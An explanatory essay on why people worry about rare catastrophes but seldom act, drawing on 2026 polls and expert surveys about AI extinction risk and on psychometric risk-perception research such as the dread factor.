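# What makes people worry about unlikely catastrophes, and what makes them act

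## What counts as concern, action and a rare catastrophe

Psychologists and economists have worked since about the 1970s on risk perception, the study of how people judge dangers and decide what to do about them. One of their oldest observations is that people's worry about a danger is not proportional to the number of deaths it causes. A plane crash can fill the news for two weeks while far more people die on the roads. People can also worry about a danger without doing much about it. The main current example is human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI), which most Americans told pollsters in September 2026 worried them, though few have done anything about it.

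Explaining a gap like that takes some care with words, because "people care about this" can mean several things that do not go together.

### Concern, salience, willingness and action

Concern is how worried people say they are about a risk when asked. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people name or vote on. Willingness to act is what people say they would do. Action is what an observer could record them doing, such as signing a petition, giving money, joining a protest or contacting a representative.

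Suppose a voter tells a pollster that she is very worried AI could wipe out humanity. When he asks for the most important problem facing the country, she names the cost of housing. She says she would certainly sign a petition for stricter rules on AI, but no petition reaches her, she doesn't look for one, and a year later she has done nothing. Her concern and willingness are high, but the issue has low salience for her and she has taken no action. She hasn't lied or contradicted herself. Reporting a worry takes no effort, and she can be just as worried about ten other things, but to name the most important problem she has to rank them. Saying she would sign a petition commits her to nothing, whereas signing one takes a few minutes and campaigning takes evenings, and both require an opportunity as well as a motive.

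AI researchers show the first half of this pattern. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed them since 2016, asked how much concern various scenarios for the next thirty years deserved. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, 46% thought that powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own account, answers no, and Portfolio reports that 3% named existential risk. The samples differ, so the drop from 46% to 3% is not an exact measurement. But one would expect far fewer people to name a risk as their greatest worry than to rate it as concerning when asked about it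 directly.

Action is also hard to define, because the same belief can lead to opposite behaviour. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with humanity's future, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and has stayed in his job. He told the non-profit Palisade Research that he would leave if he did not think his work reduced the risk, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Both men are acting on their concern. Few other people have such a job, so for the general public the behaviour worth counting is ordinary political action.

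### Expected deaths

Judging whether people worry "too much" or "too little" about something requires a measure. The usual one is expected deaths, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Three invented hazards illustrate this.

| Hazard | Chance in any one year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year | Chance of happening within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
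| Chronic | certain | 1,000, one at a time | 1,000 | certain |
| Million-death | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 | about 5% |
| Extinction | 1 in 8 million | 8 billion | 1,000 | about 1 in 160,000 |

If an event has a chance *p* of happening each year, independently of other years, its chance of happening at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The last column uses this formula, which gives 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%, for the million-death hazard.

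By the yardstick, the three hazards are equal, but people living through those fifty years would experience them very differently. The chronic hazard kills 50,000 people, which produces death certificates, a trend line and a way to check whether a remedy works. The million-death hazard has a 19 in 20 chance of not occurring in that time, so a person who judges it by experience will probably conclude, wrongly, that it is harmless. Nobody would survive an extinction to record it, so any estimate of its probability has to come from arguments, models or smaller events that somebody takes to be warnings.

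Comparing hazards by expected deaths does not settle whether a million deaths on one day are worse than a million spread over a thousand years. It also leaves out the later generations who would never exist after an extinction. Someone who counts their absence as a further loss can rank the extinction hazard far above the chronic one without making an arithmetic error. A mismatch between worry and expected deaths therefore needs explaining, and the explanation may be a bias or a difference in values.

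### Four ways in which hazards differ

Real hazards differ in kind as well as in how likely and how harmful they are. Chronic hazards kill people one at a time over years, while catastrophic ones can kill many at once. Some hazards are personal, so one person's odds can be much worse than her neighbour's, while others threaten a whole population together. Some are familiar and others have no precedent. People can protect themselves against some hazards, for example by giving up cigarettes or wearing a seat belt, but only joint action can reduce others.

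These four features can vary separately, so risks don't fall on a single scale from smoking to AI extinction. Outdoor air pollution is chronic and familiar, yet a single household can do little about it. An earthquake is sudden and strikes a whole city, but cities have long records of earthquakes, and homeowners can bolt their houses to the foundations. A good test changes one feature and holds the others constant. Smoking and AI extinction differ in all four, so if people treat them differently, the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

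AI fits only loosely at its end of the scale. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates human extinction, in which every living human dies, from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over their future and any means of regaining it. Disempowerment could come gradually, without an initial disaster, and kill nobody. Its expected deaths would then be zero, though few people would call it harmless. The distinction matters for the estimates because the best-known survey question combines extinction and disempowerment.

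### Is extinction from AI unlikely?

Many of the people who study or build AI would object to calling an AI catastrophe "rare". AI Impacts carried out the newest large survey of them, the fourth in its series, in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The survey asked how probable it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the same question a year earlier. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

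These numbers are respectable but have weaknesses. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues, and about one in ten replied. Its analysts think staff at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in such venues. The answers also predate AI developments in 2025 and 2026. The middle of the distribution doesn't show how widely individual answers varied, from 0% to 100% in the 2023 round, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

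People who repeat the survey result often lose the question's exact wording. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns against building AI far smarter than humans, put the researchers' median view at about 10% that "this technology kills us all". But the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, and nobody can tell how the respondents divided their 10% between the two. The main version of the question also has no deadline, though that may matter less than it seems. In 2023 AI Impacts gave some respondents a version limited to the next hundred years, and the medians for all three versions were either 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The researchers may have thought a deadline made little difference, or they may have been choosing round numbers.

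In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked its panel of AI experts a narrower question. It asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median of 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. By 2030, the medians are 0.08% and 1%. Extinction within five years would also count as such a catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster can't give it a higher probability. These experts therefore appear less alarmed than those who answered AI Impacts, although the institute's question left out disempowerment and stopped at 2100.

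Experts give higher probabilities when "catastrophe" is defined more loosely. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged different kinds of AI risk in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, but a loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic even if nobody died. Two small press surveys from the autumn of 2026 are more relevant here. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October, and more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* In November, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction before 2050 "or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future" (translated). Three mathematics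 professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg answered 60–80%, some respondents thought the risk was low, and others said too little is known to give a number, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

Individual researchers have been blunter, usually without being asked a set question. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend. He wrote in September 2026 that AI "could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that current models pose a low risk, and that he worries about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arising once AI systems improve themselves. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports both statements. The BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work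 underlies modern AI, about a similar figure. He said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", then called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes his reply.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss in the same Palisade series as Nanda. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that the most likely outcome is that literally everyone dies. Paul Christiano, another well-known alignment researcher, gave no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term,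 which is again different from extinction.

On the other side, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued that the danger of an AI takeover is overblown, and TVW quotes him as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which collects older statements with mixed definitions, lists his estimate as under 0.01% and that of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as 99.9%. Other critics question the reasoning. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that these are not. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who holds doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, doubts that an engineered virus is a likely route to extinction, though it is often proposed as one, because making it requires so many steps to succeed in the right order.

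The named researchers are a poor sample of their profession. People who expect disaster have more reason to talk to journalists, and Palisade admits that it recruited through its own contacts and ended up with too many safety staff. The surveys have better samples. But neither the named researchers nor the survey respondents have a record of forecasting extinctions against which to check their numbers. The numbers are therefore weak evidence of the actual probability, though they are good evidence that informed people disagree enormously about it.

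The two estimates imply very different numbers of expected deaths per year. Hubinger's 10%, spread evenly over ten years, is about 1% a year, or more than 80 million expected deaths annually, compared with 1,000 for each hazard in the table. LeCun's listed figure of 0.01% has no deadline, but spread over a century it is one in a million a year, or 8,000 expected deaths annually. People who agree with Hubinger will therefore wonder why so few people act, while those who agree with LeCun will wonder why so many worry.

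### Five explanations

Researchers have offered five main explanations for why people's worry and action are out of proportion to expected deaths. The first is dread, the fear of hazards that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and able to kill many people at once, more or less regardless of how many deaths are expected. The second is that people treat a risk as zero once they think it unlikely enough. The third is that even badly frightened people do nothing unless they believe that they can do something and that it would work. The fourth is social influence, since people pick up their worries from the media and from sources they trust, and seldom act until an organised group asks them to. The fifth is that there isn't much to explain, because doing little can be a reasonable choice for someone whose own effort would change almost nothing and who would share in any success anyway.

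## How many people fear extinction from AI, and how few act on it

Pollsters ran at least four national surveys in September 2026 on how dangerous Americans think AI is. The subject was in the news because Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic and the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026, includes the most direct question about survival. It found that 38% of adults are very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25% are not so concerned or not concerned at all.

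Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 adults online for the news outlet Politico on 13–15 September. It asked how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought this almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that the same share of Trump and Harris voters, 17%, answered "almost certain". More Harris voters (26%) than Trump voters (17%) called the risk significant.

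The other two polls covered harm in general. Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults for Reuters over four days ending on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Quinnipiac's total was the same, but this is a coincidence, because "serious harm to society" could mean lost jobs or hacked banks. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS on 16–18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of them worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Quinnipiac found the same order: 52% of its respondents were more concerned about people using AI against humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting autonomously.

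In October, Ipsos polled people for ABC News and the Washington Post about several possible consequences of AI's growth. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, the lowest figure for any risk in the poll. Hacking of secure computer systems was highest, at 73%, followed by the loss of many jobs at 65%, people losing the ability to make their own decisions at 62%, and greater inequality at 54%.

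Quinnipiac found that 38% were very concerned, Public First that 37% called the risk significant or almost certain, and Ipsos that 33% called it high. The firms worded their questions differently but got similar results, which is decent evidence that a third or slightly more of American adults regard AI as a serious threat to human survival. Another quarter to a third agree that there is some threat but choose a milder answer.

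The 17% who are almost certain are harder to interpret. Taken literally, their answers mean that one American adult in six is more pessimistic than all but a few AI researchers. Some no doubt mean it, but "eventually" sets no deadline, so someone who expects extinction in a thousand years could give the same answer. Others may have picked the strongest option just to show that they dislike AI.

Most people don't seem to dismiss the warnings as marketing. About half of Public First's respondents thought AI leaders mean it when they say the technology could kill humanity, and 26% thought they say it as marketing. Yet 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in those leaders.

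### AI's rank among other worries

None of these questions made people choose between AI and other worries, such as the price of petrol, but Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) allows a comparison of economic worries. Pew surveyed 5,062 adults between 28 September and 4 October, and half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Many more were very concerned about the prices of petrol and energy (74%), food and consumer goods (73%), healthcare (69%) and housing (66%). About as many were very concerned about people being unable to find work (48%), and far fewer about the stock market (21%). Such rankings can change quickly. In January, before the United States' military conflict with Iran, only 43% were very concerned about petrol and energy prices.

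AI ranked high in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, which first included questions about it in 2026. Just under 52% of respondents were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process (third), and 49.7% feared its effect on the economy (seventh). The top two fears were corrupt officials, at 61.1%, and a new world war, at 58%. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* notes that the differences between third and tenth place fall within the margin of error. According to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, the survey interviewed 1,221 adults on 7–21 April, so AI was already a common fear months before the September warnings. However, neither of the AI fears in the top ten was about extinction.

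Even fewer people worry about losing their own jobs. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers told Gallup they worried technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. That is well below the 65% who told Ipsos that AI carries a high risk of eliminating many jobs. People evidently expect much of the damage to fall on others.

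Before the midterm elections of 3 November, Gallup telephoned 1,057 registered voters on 1–19 October and asked how important each of 11 issues was to their vote. The economy and healthcare led, with 50% calling each extremely important, followed by the war in Iran with 47% (UA.News, *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*). In another survey, by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

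AI did affect the election through data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI systems run. They were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities opposed having one built in their own community. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, had both made data centres central to their campaigns. Voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them, so the opposition isn't only about noise and water. But a vote against a data centre is very weak evidence that the voter fears extinction.

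Climate change also ranks low as an election issue. It came last of Gallup's 11 issues, with 29% calling it extremely important. Yet many people consider it a threat to humanity's existence, and in Britain it is the one people name most often.

For *British public perception of existential risks*, a report by the research group Rethink Priorities, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years", without offering suggestions. They estimated that 58% of Britons would name climate change, 42% nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 25% cosmic events such as asteroids. Only 9% would name AI, just behind natural disasters. An earlier survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, using the same kind of open question, found that 7% of people in the United States and 11% in the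 Netherlands named AI.

The best-known figure for everyday worry comes from a poll of 2,444 American adults in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated that 72% worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, while fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. The researchers didn't ask the same question about anything else, so we can't tell from the poll whether 72% is unusually high. Many people may also worry little about nuclear war from day to day. Those who expected AI to do more harm than good were especially likely to worry, and this expectation was more closely linked to worry than a belief in extinction was. The researchers suggest this is because losing a job is easier to imagine than human extinction, though they add that a general question about harm may capture more kinds of concern.

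Both of these surveys predate the events of 2026, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of either since. There also appears to be no published 2026 figure for how many people name AI when asked an open question about the country's most important problem, which is the plainest test of salience. The numbers have very probably risen since September, when 69% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. The claim that AI extinction is far from most people's minds therefore rests on old measurements. The newer evidence, from elections and household costs, shows only that other things matter more to voters.

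### How the question changes the answer

The share of people who seem to fear extinction from AI ranges from 4% to 73%, depending on the question.

| What people answered | Where and when | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | US, September 2026 | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | US, September 2026 | 63% | The Express Tribune |
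| A high risk of human extinction from AI's growth | US, October 2026 | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | US, April 2023 | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
| The same within 10 years | US, April 2023 | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction, unprompted | Britain, summer 2024 | 9% | Elsey and Moss |
| AI as the single likeliest cause, chosen from a list | US, April 2023 | 4% | Rethink Priorities |

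Some of the spread is due to the polls being up to three years apart, but much of it comes from the wording. For example, as Rethink Priorities noted about an earlier YouGov question, people might use "concerned" to say how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Quinnipiac's question also includes "could" and "potentially", so someone who puts the chance at 1% can truthfully say she is very concerned. Asking how likely extinction is within ten years avoids this ambiguity.

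The share of people who call extinction likely also depends on the deadline in the question. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction and gave no date, 44% said very or somewhat likely. In the same month, Rethink Priorities set limits of 10 and 50 years and got the much lower figures in the table. The two surveys used different answer scales, so the deadline doesn't explain the whole drop. But within the Rethink Priorities survey, the share more than doubled from the 10-year to the 50-year version.

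In 2023, YouGov asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. About 17% picked AI, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted in Elsey and Moss's survey a year later. Elsey and Moss point out that YouGov's figure should have been lower, because its respondents gave about two answers on average, while nearly all of their own gave three. Most other threats did score lower in YouGov's poll. They suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but feel silly writing it down.

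There is some evidence that people are embarrassed to admit they fear extinction from AI. In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked people to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the share who said they thought so themselves. Some respondents may have attributed to others an opinion they were embarrassed to admit. They may just as easily have overestimated how alarmed other people are, and the researchers couldn't tell which.

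Support for AI policies also depends on what the question proposes. CBS reports that very few Americans want to stop AI completely. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In Public First's poll, 48% favoured a pause "to reduce risks". These results are compatible because the proposals differ, and the milder ones attract more support. Quinnipiac's respondents agreed much more widely on measures that wouldn't by themselves stop development. 91% thought it very or somewhat important that the United States establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

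Wording matters most when people compare surveys over time. Campaigners have quoted the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, as finding that public concern about loss of control over AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If true, that would be a large fall, and a surprising one given the American polls. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who think AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March, though the rise is no larger than the poll's margin of error. The share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between Quinnipiac's March and September polls. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% held this view in an AP-NORC poll in October.

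The Seismic and American figures may not conflict. Opinion in five countries can move differently from opinion in one, and concern about loss of control is different from a view of AI's overall impact. Seismic's two numbers also circulate without the wording of either question, and they show a trend only if the same question was put to the same population and the same answers were counted. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were "very" or "somewhat" concerned and 38% were "very" concerned, so the choice of which answers to count can shift the result by 35 points without any change in opinion. That is more than Seismic's reported fall. Such a difference in counting may not explain Seismic's result, but until someone sets out both questions, the fall is poor evidence that the public has stopped worrying.

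Americans' concern about extinction from AI has probably grown since 2023, but by less than a direct comparison of polls suggests. In 2023 YouGov found 46% very or somewhat concerned that AI might "end the human race". Quinnipiac later found 73% concerned, but its question used a weaker phrase, "potentially threaten human survival", which must account for some of the 27-point difference.

### What people have done

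PauseAI, an international group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, held its largest protest until then in London in February 2026. About 300 people came. If 9% of British adults would name AI as a likely cause of extinction, that is about 5 million people, or roughly 17,000 for every protester. The comparison is a little unfair, since people can list AI among the three most likely causes without thinking extinction from it is at all likely, and most of them live a long way from London. But the gap would still be huge if either number were wrong by a factor of ten.

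Protest is also among the more demanding ways to act on worry. A crowd count of 300 leaves out everyone who writes to a representative, pays a membership fee or signs something at home, so it undercounts the Britons who have acted. More people take easier actions when someone offers them. In a 2026 experiment by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, over a quarter of the British adults offered a real petition for AI regulation signed it.

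Opponents of data centres have found supporters much more easily. At about the time of the London march, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. By the middle of the year, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were reportedly organising against such projects. Some town meetings drew so many people that they had to move outdoors. Local opposition reportedly stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.

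Signing a petition takes less effort than spending a day at a march in London, so the two aren't equivalent. But people also fill meetings to oppose data centres, and politicians have won office by opposing them, which nobody seems to have done by campaigning on extinction. So the public does act on some concerns about AI. Americans who dislike a nearby data centre will sign petitions, attend meetings and vote, while a larger number will tell a pollster that AI threatens human survival and do nothing more about it.

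The polls exaggerate concern to some extent. Some of the 73% were agreeing with a mild statement that they might not have thought of on their own, and there is little reason to expect them to protest. But about a third of respondents chose the strongest answers in each of three separate polls. A third of American adults is more than 80 million people, so if even one in a thousand of them joined a protest, more than 80,000 people would attend.

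The question is therefore why so few of the people who fear extinction from AI act on that fear. Campaigners could address a lack of concern by telling people more about the danger, but that might achieve little if people are already worried and something else is holding them back. We can't tell what that is from the data-centre campaigns alone. A proposed building is nearby, familiar and due for a decision on a known date, and a few hundred neighbours can stop it, whereas extinction from AI has none of those features.

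## The view that dread decides which risks people fear

Experts and the public can rank the same dangers very differently. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared how several groups of Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Experts put motor vehicles first, smoking second and nuclear power twentieth. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first, motor vehicles second and smoking fourth.

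When the three psychologists asked laypeople to estimate deaths per year, the answers were fairly close to the technical estimates. They concluded that experts and laypeople meant different things by "risk". The experts' ratings closely followed annual deaths, whereas laypeople also considered whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations.

That is a defensible way to think about risk. A thousand deaths a year among mountaineers, who chose to climb, are arguably less of a public problem than a thousand among people living beside a factory they never agreed to. Treating the two as equal is also a value judgement, and scientists have no special authority to make it for everyone else.

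Values explain only part of the disagreement. In *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 article by the same team, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year turned out disastrous, and over 25% expected at least 100,000. An official safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in the next year. The respondents may have been counting later cancer deaths too, but many clearly expected a nuclear disaster to be far worse than the engineers did.

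People may also have good reason to react strongly to an accident that kills few or none. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, but it suggested that nobody understood the technology well enough to control it. Slovic and colleagues tested this idea by asking 21 women to judge ten invented accidents, including a bus skidding on ice, which killed 27 people, and the partial melting of a reactor core, which killed one. The number of deaths predicted how much suffering the women thought an accident would cause, but not how worried they would be over the next few days or how much effort they thought should go into preventing a repeat. Those two answers depended on how much the accident revealed about the hazard.

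### From ratings to a map of hazards

The team used a method they called the psychometric paradigm to find out which features of a hazard go with high ratings of risk. Fischhoff led the original 1978 study of members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated it in 2013 with 75 Americans, using the same 30 hazards and almost the same instructions (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

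Some participants rated how likely people were to die from each hazard. They gave the least risky hazard a 10 and rated the others relative to it, so a 20 meant twice as risky. Other participants rated benefits in the same way. Everyone then scored each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine scales. Four covered whether people face the risk voluntarily, how soon it kills, and how well scientists and the people exposed to it understand it. The other five covered whether skill can avert it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how much people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

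The researchers average these scores over all participants and then calculate how strongly each pair of scales is correlated across the 30 hazards. In 2013, the more dreaded hazards also tended to be rated as more likely to be fatal (a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match) and more likely to kill many people at once (0.68). Hazards rated as newer tended to be rated as less well understood by the people exposed to them.

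When scales overlap this much, a few composite scores can stand in for all nine. Factor analysis finds the composites, called factors, that preserve as much as possible of the variation between hazards. With two factors, a hazard's rating on any one scale, measured from that scale's average, is roughly

rating ≈ *a*₁ × (score on factor 1) + *a*₂ × (score on factor 2)

The hazard's two scores are the same for every scale. The loadings, *a*₁ and *a*₂, differ from scale to scale and show how strongly each scale is related to each factor. Researchers name the factors themselves, choosing a label for each that fits the scales with large loadings on it.

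In the 2013 data, one factor, the dread factor, had large loadings for dread (0.90), lack of control (0.88) and deaths in large numbers (0.85), with smaller ones for fatal outcomes and involuntary exposure. The other, usually called unknown risk, combined newness, delayed effects and poor understanding. Together they accounted for 84% of the variation in the nine scales, and a third factor would have added only 6 percentage points. The scales that make up each factor can change, however, since in 1978 involuntariness and lack of control were grouped with unknown risk.

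The average ratings from 2013 show how differently people see three familiar hazards.

| Average rating in 2013 | Nuclear power | Smoking | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread (7 = most dreaded) | 5.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Kills many at once (7 = catastrophic) | 6.0 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Control (7 = controllable) | 2.2 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Choice (7 = involuntary) | 5.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Likely to be fatal (7 = certain) | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
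| Familiarity (7 = old) | 3.7 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Overall risk (least risky hazard = 10) | 64 | 56 | 50 |

People rate nuclear power about twice as high as smoking on dread, but only slightly higher on overall risk, so dread alone can't explain their risk ratings. They probably also take into account that smoking kills a great many people.

Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), probably the best-known paper in the field, maps 81 hazards with the two factors as axes. Nuclear reactor accidents and radioactive waste are in the corner for dreaded, poorly understood hazards. Smoking and cars are among the familiar hazards that people dread less. The other two corners show why the map needs both axes. Nerve gas is dreaded but well understood, while microwave ovens seemed mysterious at the time but frightened few people. In a related survey of some 90 hazards, described in *Determining Risks with Statistics—and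 with Humanity*, respondents called nuclear power involuntary, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, but said little of the kind about cars, which kill far more people each year.

Dread predicted opinion better than the other factor. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier laypeople thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings were much less closely related to either factor. The public's ranking has also been stable. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that, despite 35 years of changes in technology and a more varied group of participants, the ranking of the 30 hazards by perceived risk correlated at 0.83 with the 1978 ranking.

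### Feelings and memories as shortcuts

The map shows which features correlate with perceived risk, but not how people reach that judgement. Few people work through nine features of nuclear power before deciding it is dangerous. Psychologists have proposed two shortcuts that people may use instead.

People who use the affect heuristic judge both the risks and the benefits of something by their general good or bad feeling about it. The more they like a technology, the safer and more useful it will seem to them. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes this inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit as a consistent finding across technologies.

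Some technologies really are both useful and safe, so the relationship doesn't prove that feelings are responsible. In a better test, published in 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology, for example that nuclear power has large benefits, and asked them about the other. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their rating of the risk, although they had learned nothing new about it. A change in their overall feeling about the technology would explain this.

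Like the 1978 study, Fox-Glassman and Weber's found practically no relationship between risk and benefit across its 30 hazards. But in 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber had one group rate risks while ignoring benefits, and another rate benefits while ignoring risks. The affect heuristic is about how one person's feeling about a technology influences their judgments of both, so the result doesn't refute the heuristic. It does show that the inverse relationship doesn't hold for hazards in general.

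The other shortcut is availability, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1973 with recorded lists of names. In some lists the women were more famous and in others the men were, but the more famous sex was always slightly outnumbered. About four in five listeners wrongly said that there were more names of that sex. They could remember more of the famous names and took this as a sign that there were more of them.

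The same shortcut could make people overestimate dangers they have recently heard about, whether or not the news covers causes of death in proportion. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that ratings of "kills many at once" had risen since 1978 by 2 points for private aviation and 1.9 points for handguns. They ran their survey in August 2013, a few weeks after an airliner crashed at San Francisco and a gunman in Florida killed several people, and suggested that memories of these events had influenced the answers. That is plausible but remains a guess, because nobody had asked a similar group the same questions before the two events.

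### Objections to the dread model

Critics often complain that the psychometric studies compare averages. Slovic and colleagues checked how much this mattered by going back to the individual ratings of 95 laypeople. Across the 30 hazards, average dread correlated 0.68 with average perceived risk. Among people rating the same hazard, the correlation between dread and perceived risk averaged only 0.19. Squaring these correlations shows that dread accounts for about 46% of the variation in perceived risk between hazards, but only about 4% of the variation between people.

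Averaging people's ratings can make the link between dread and perceived risk look stronger than it is for individuals. Suppose half the variation in each person's ratings comes from shared opinions and half from personal quirks and careless mistakes. Across 95 people, the quirks and mistakes nearly cancel out. A correlation of about 0.34 between one person's dread and risk ratings could then become 0.68 in the averages, even though no one's judgement had become more consistent. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has argued for this reason that the dread model is much weaker than its supporters claim.

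Averaging is one difference between 0.68 and 0.19. Another is that the first number compares hazards and the second compares people. Nicolás Bronfman and colleagues have since argued that researchers need to keep these two differences apart. Dread could predict quite well which hazards a typical person thinks riskiest without predicting much about which of her neighbours agree with her.

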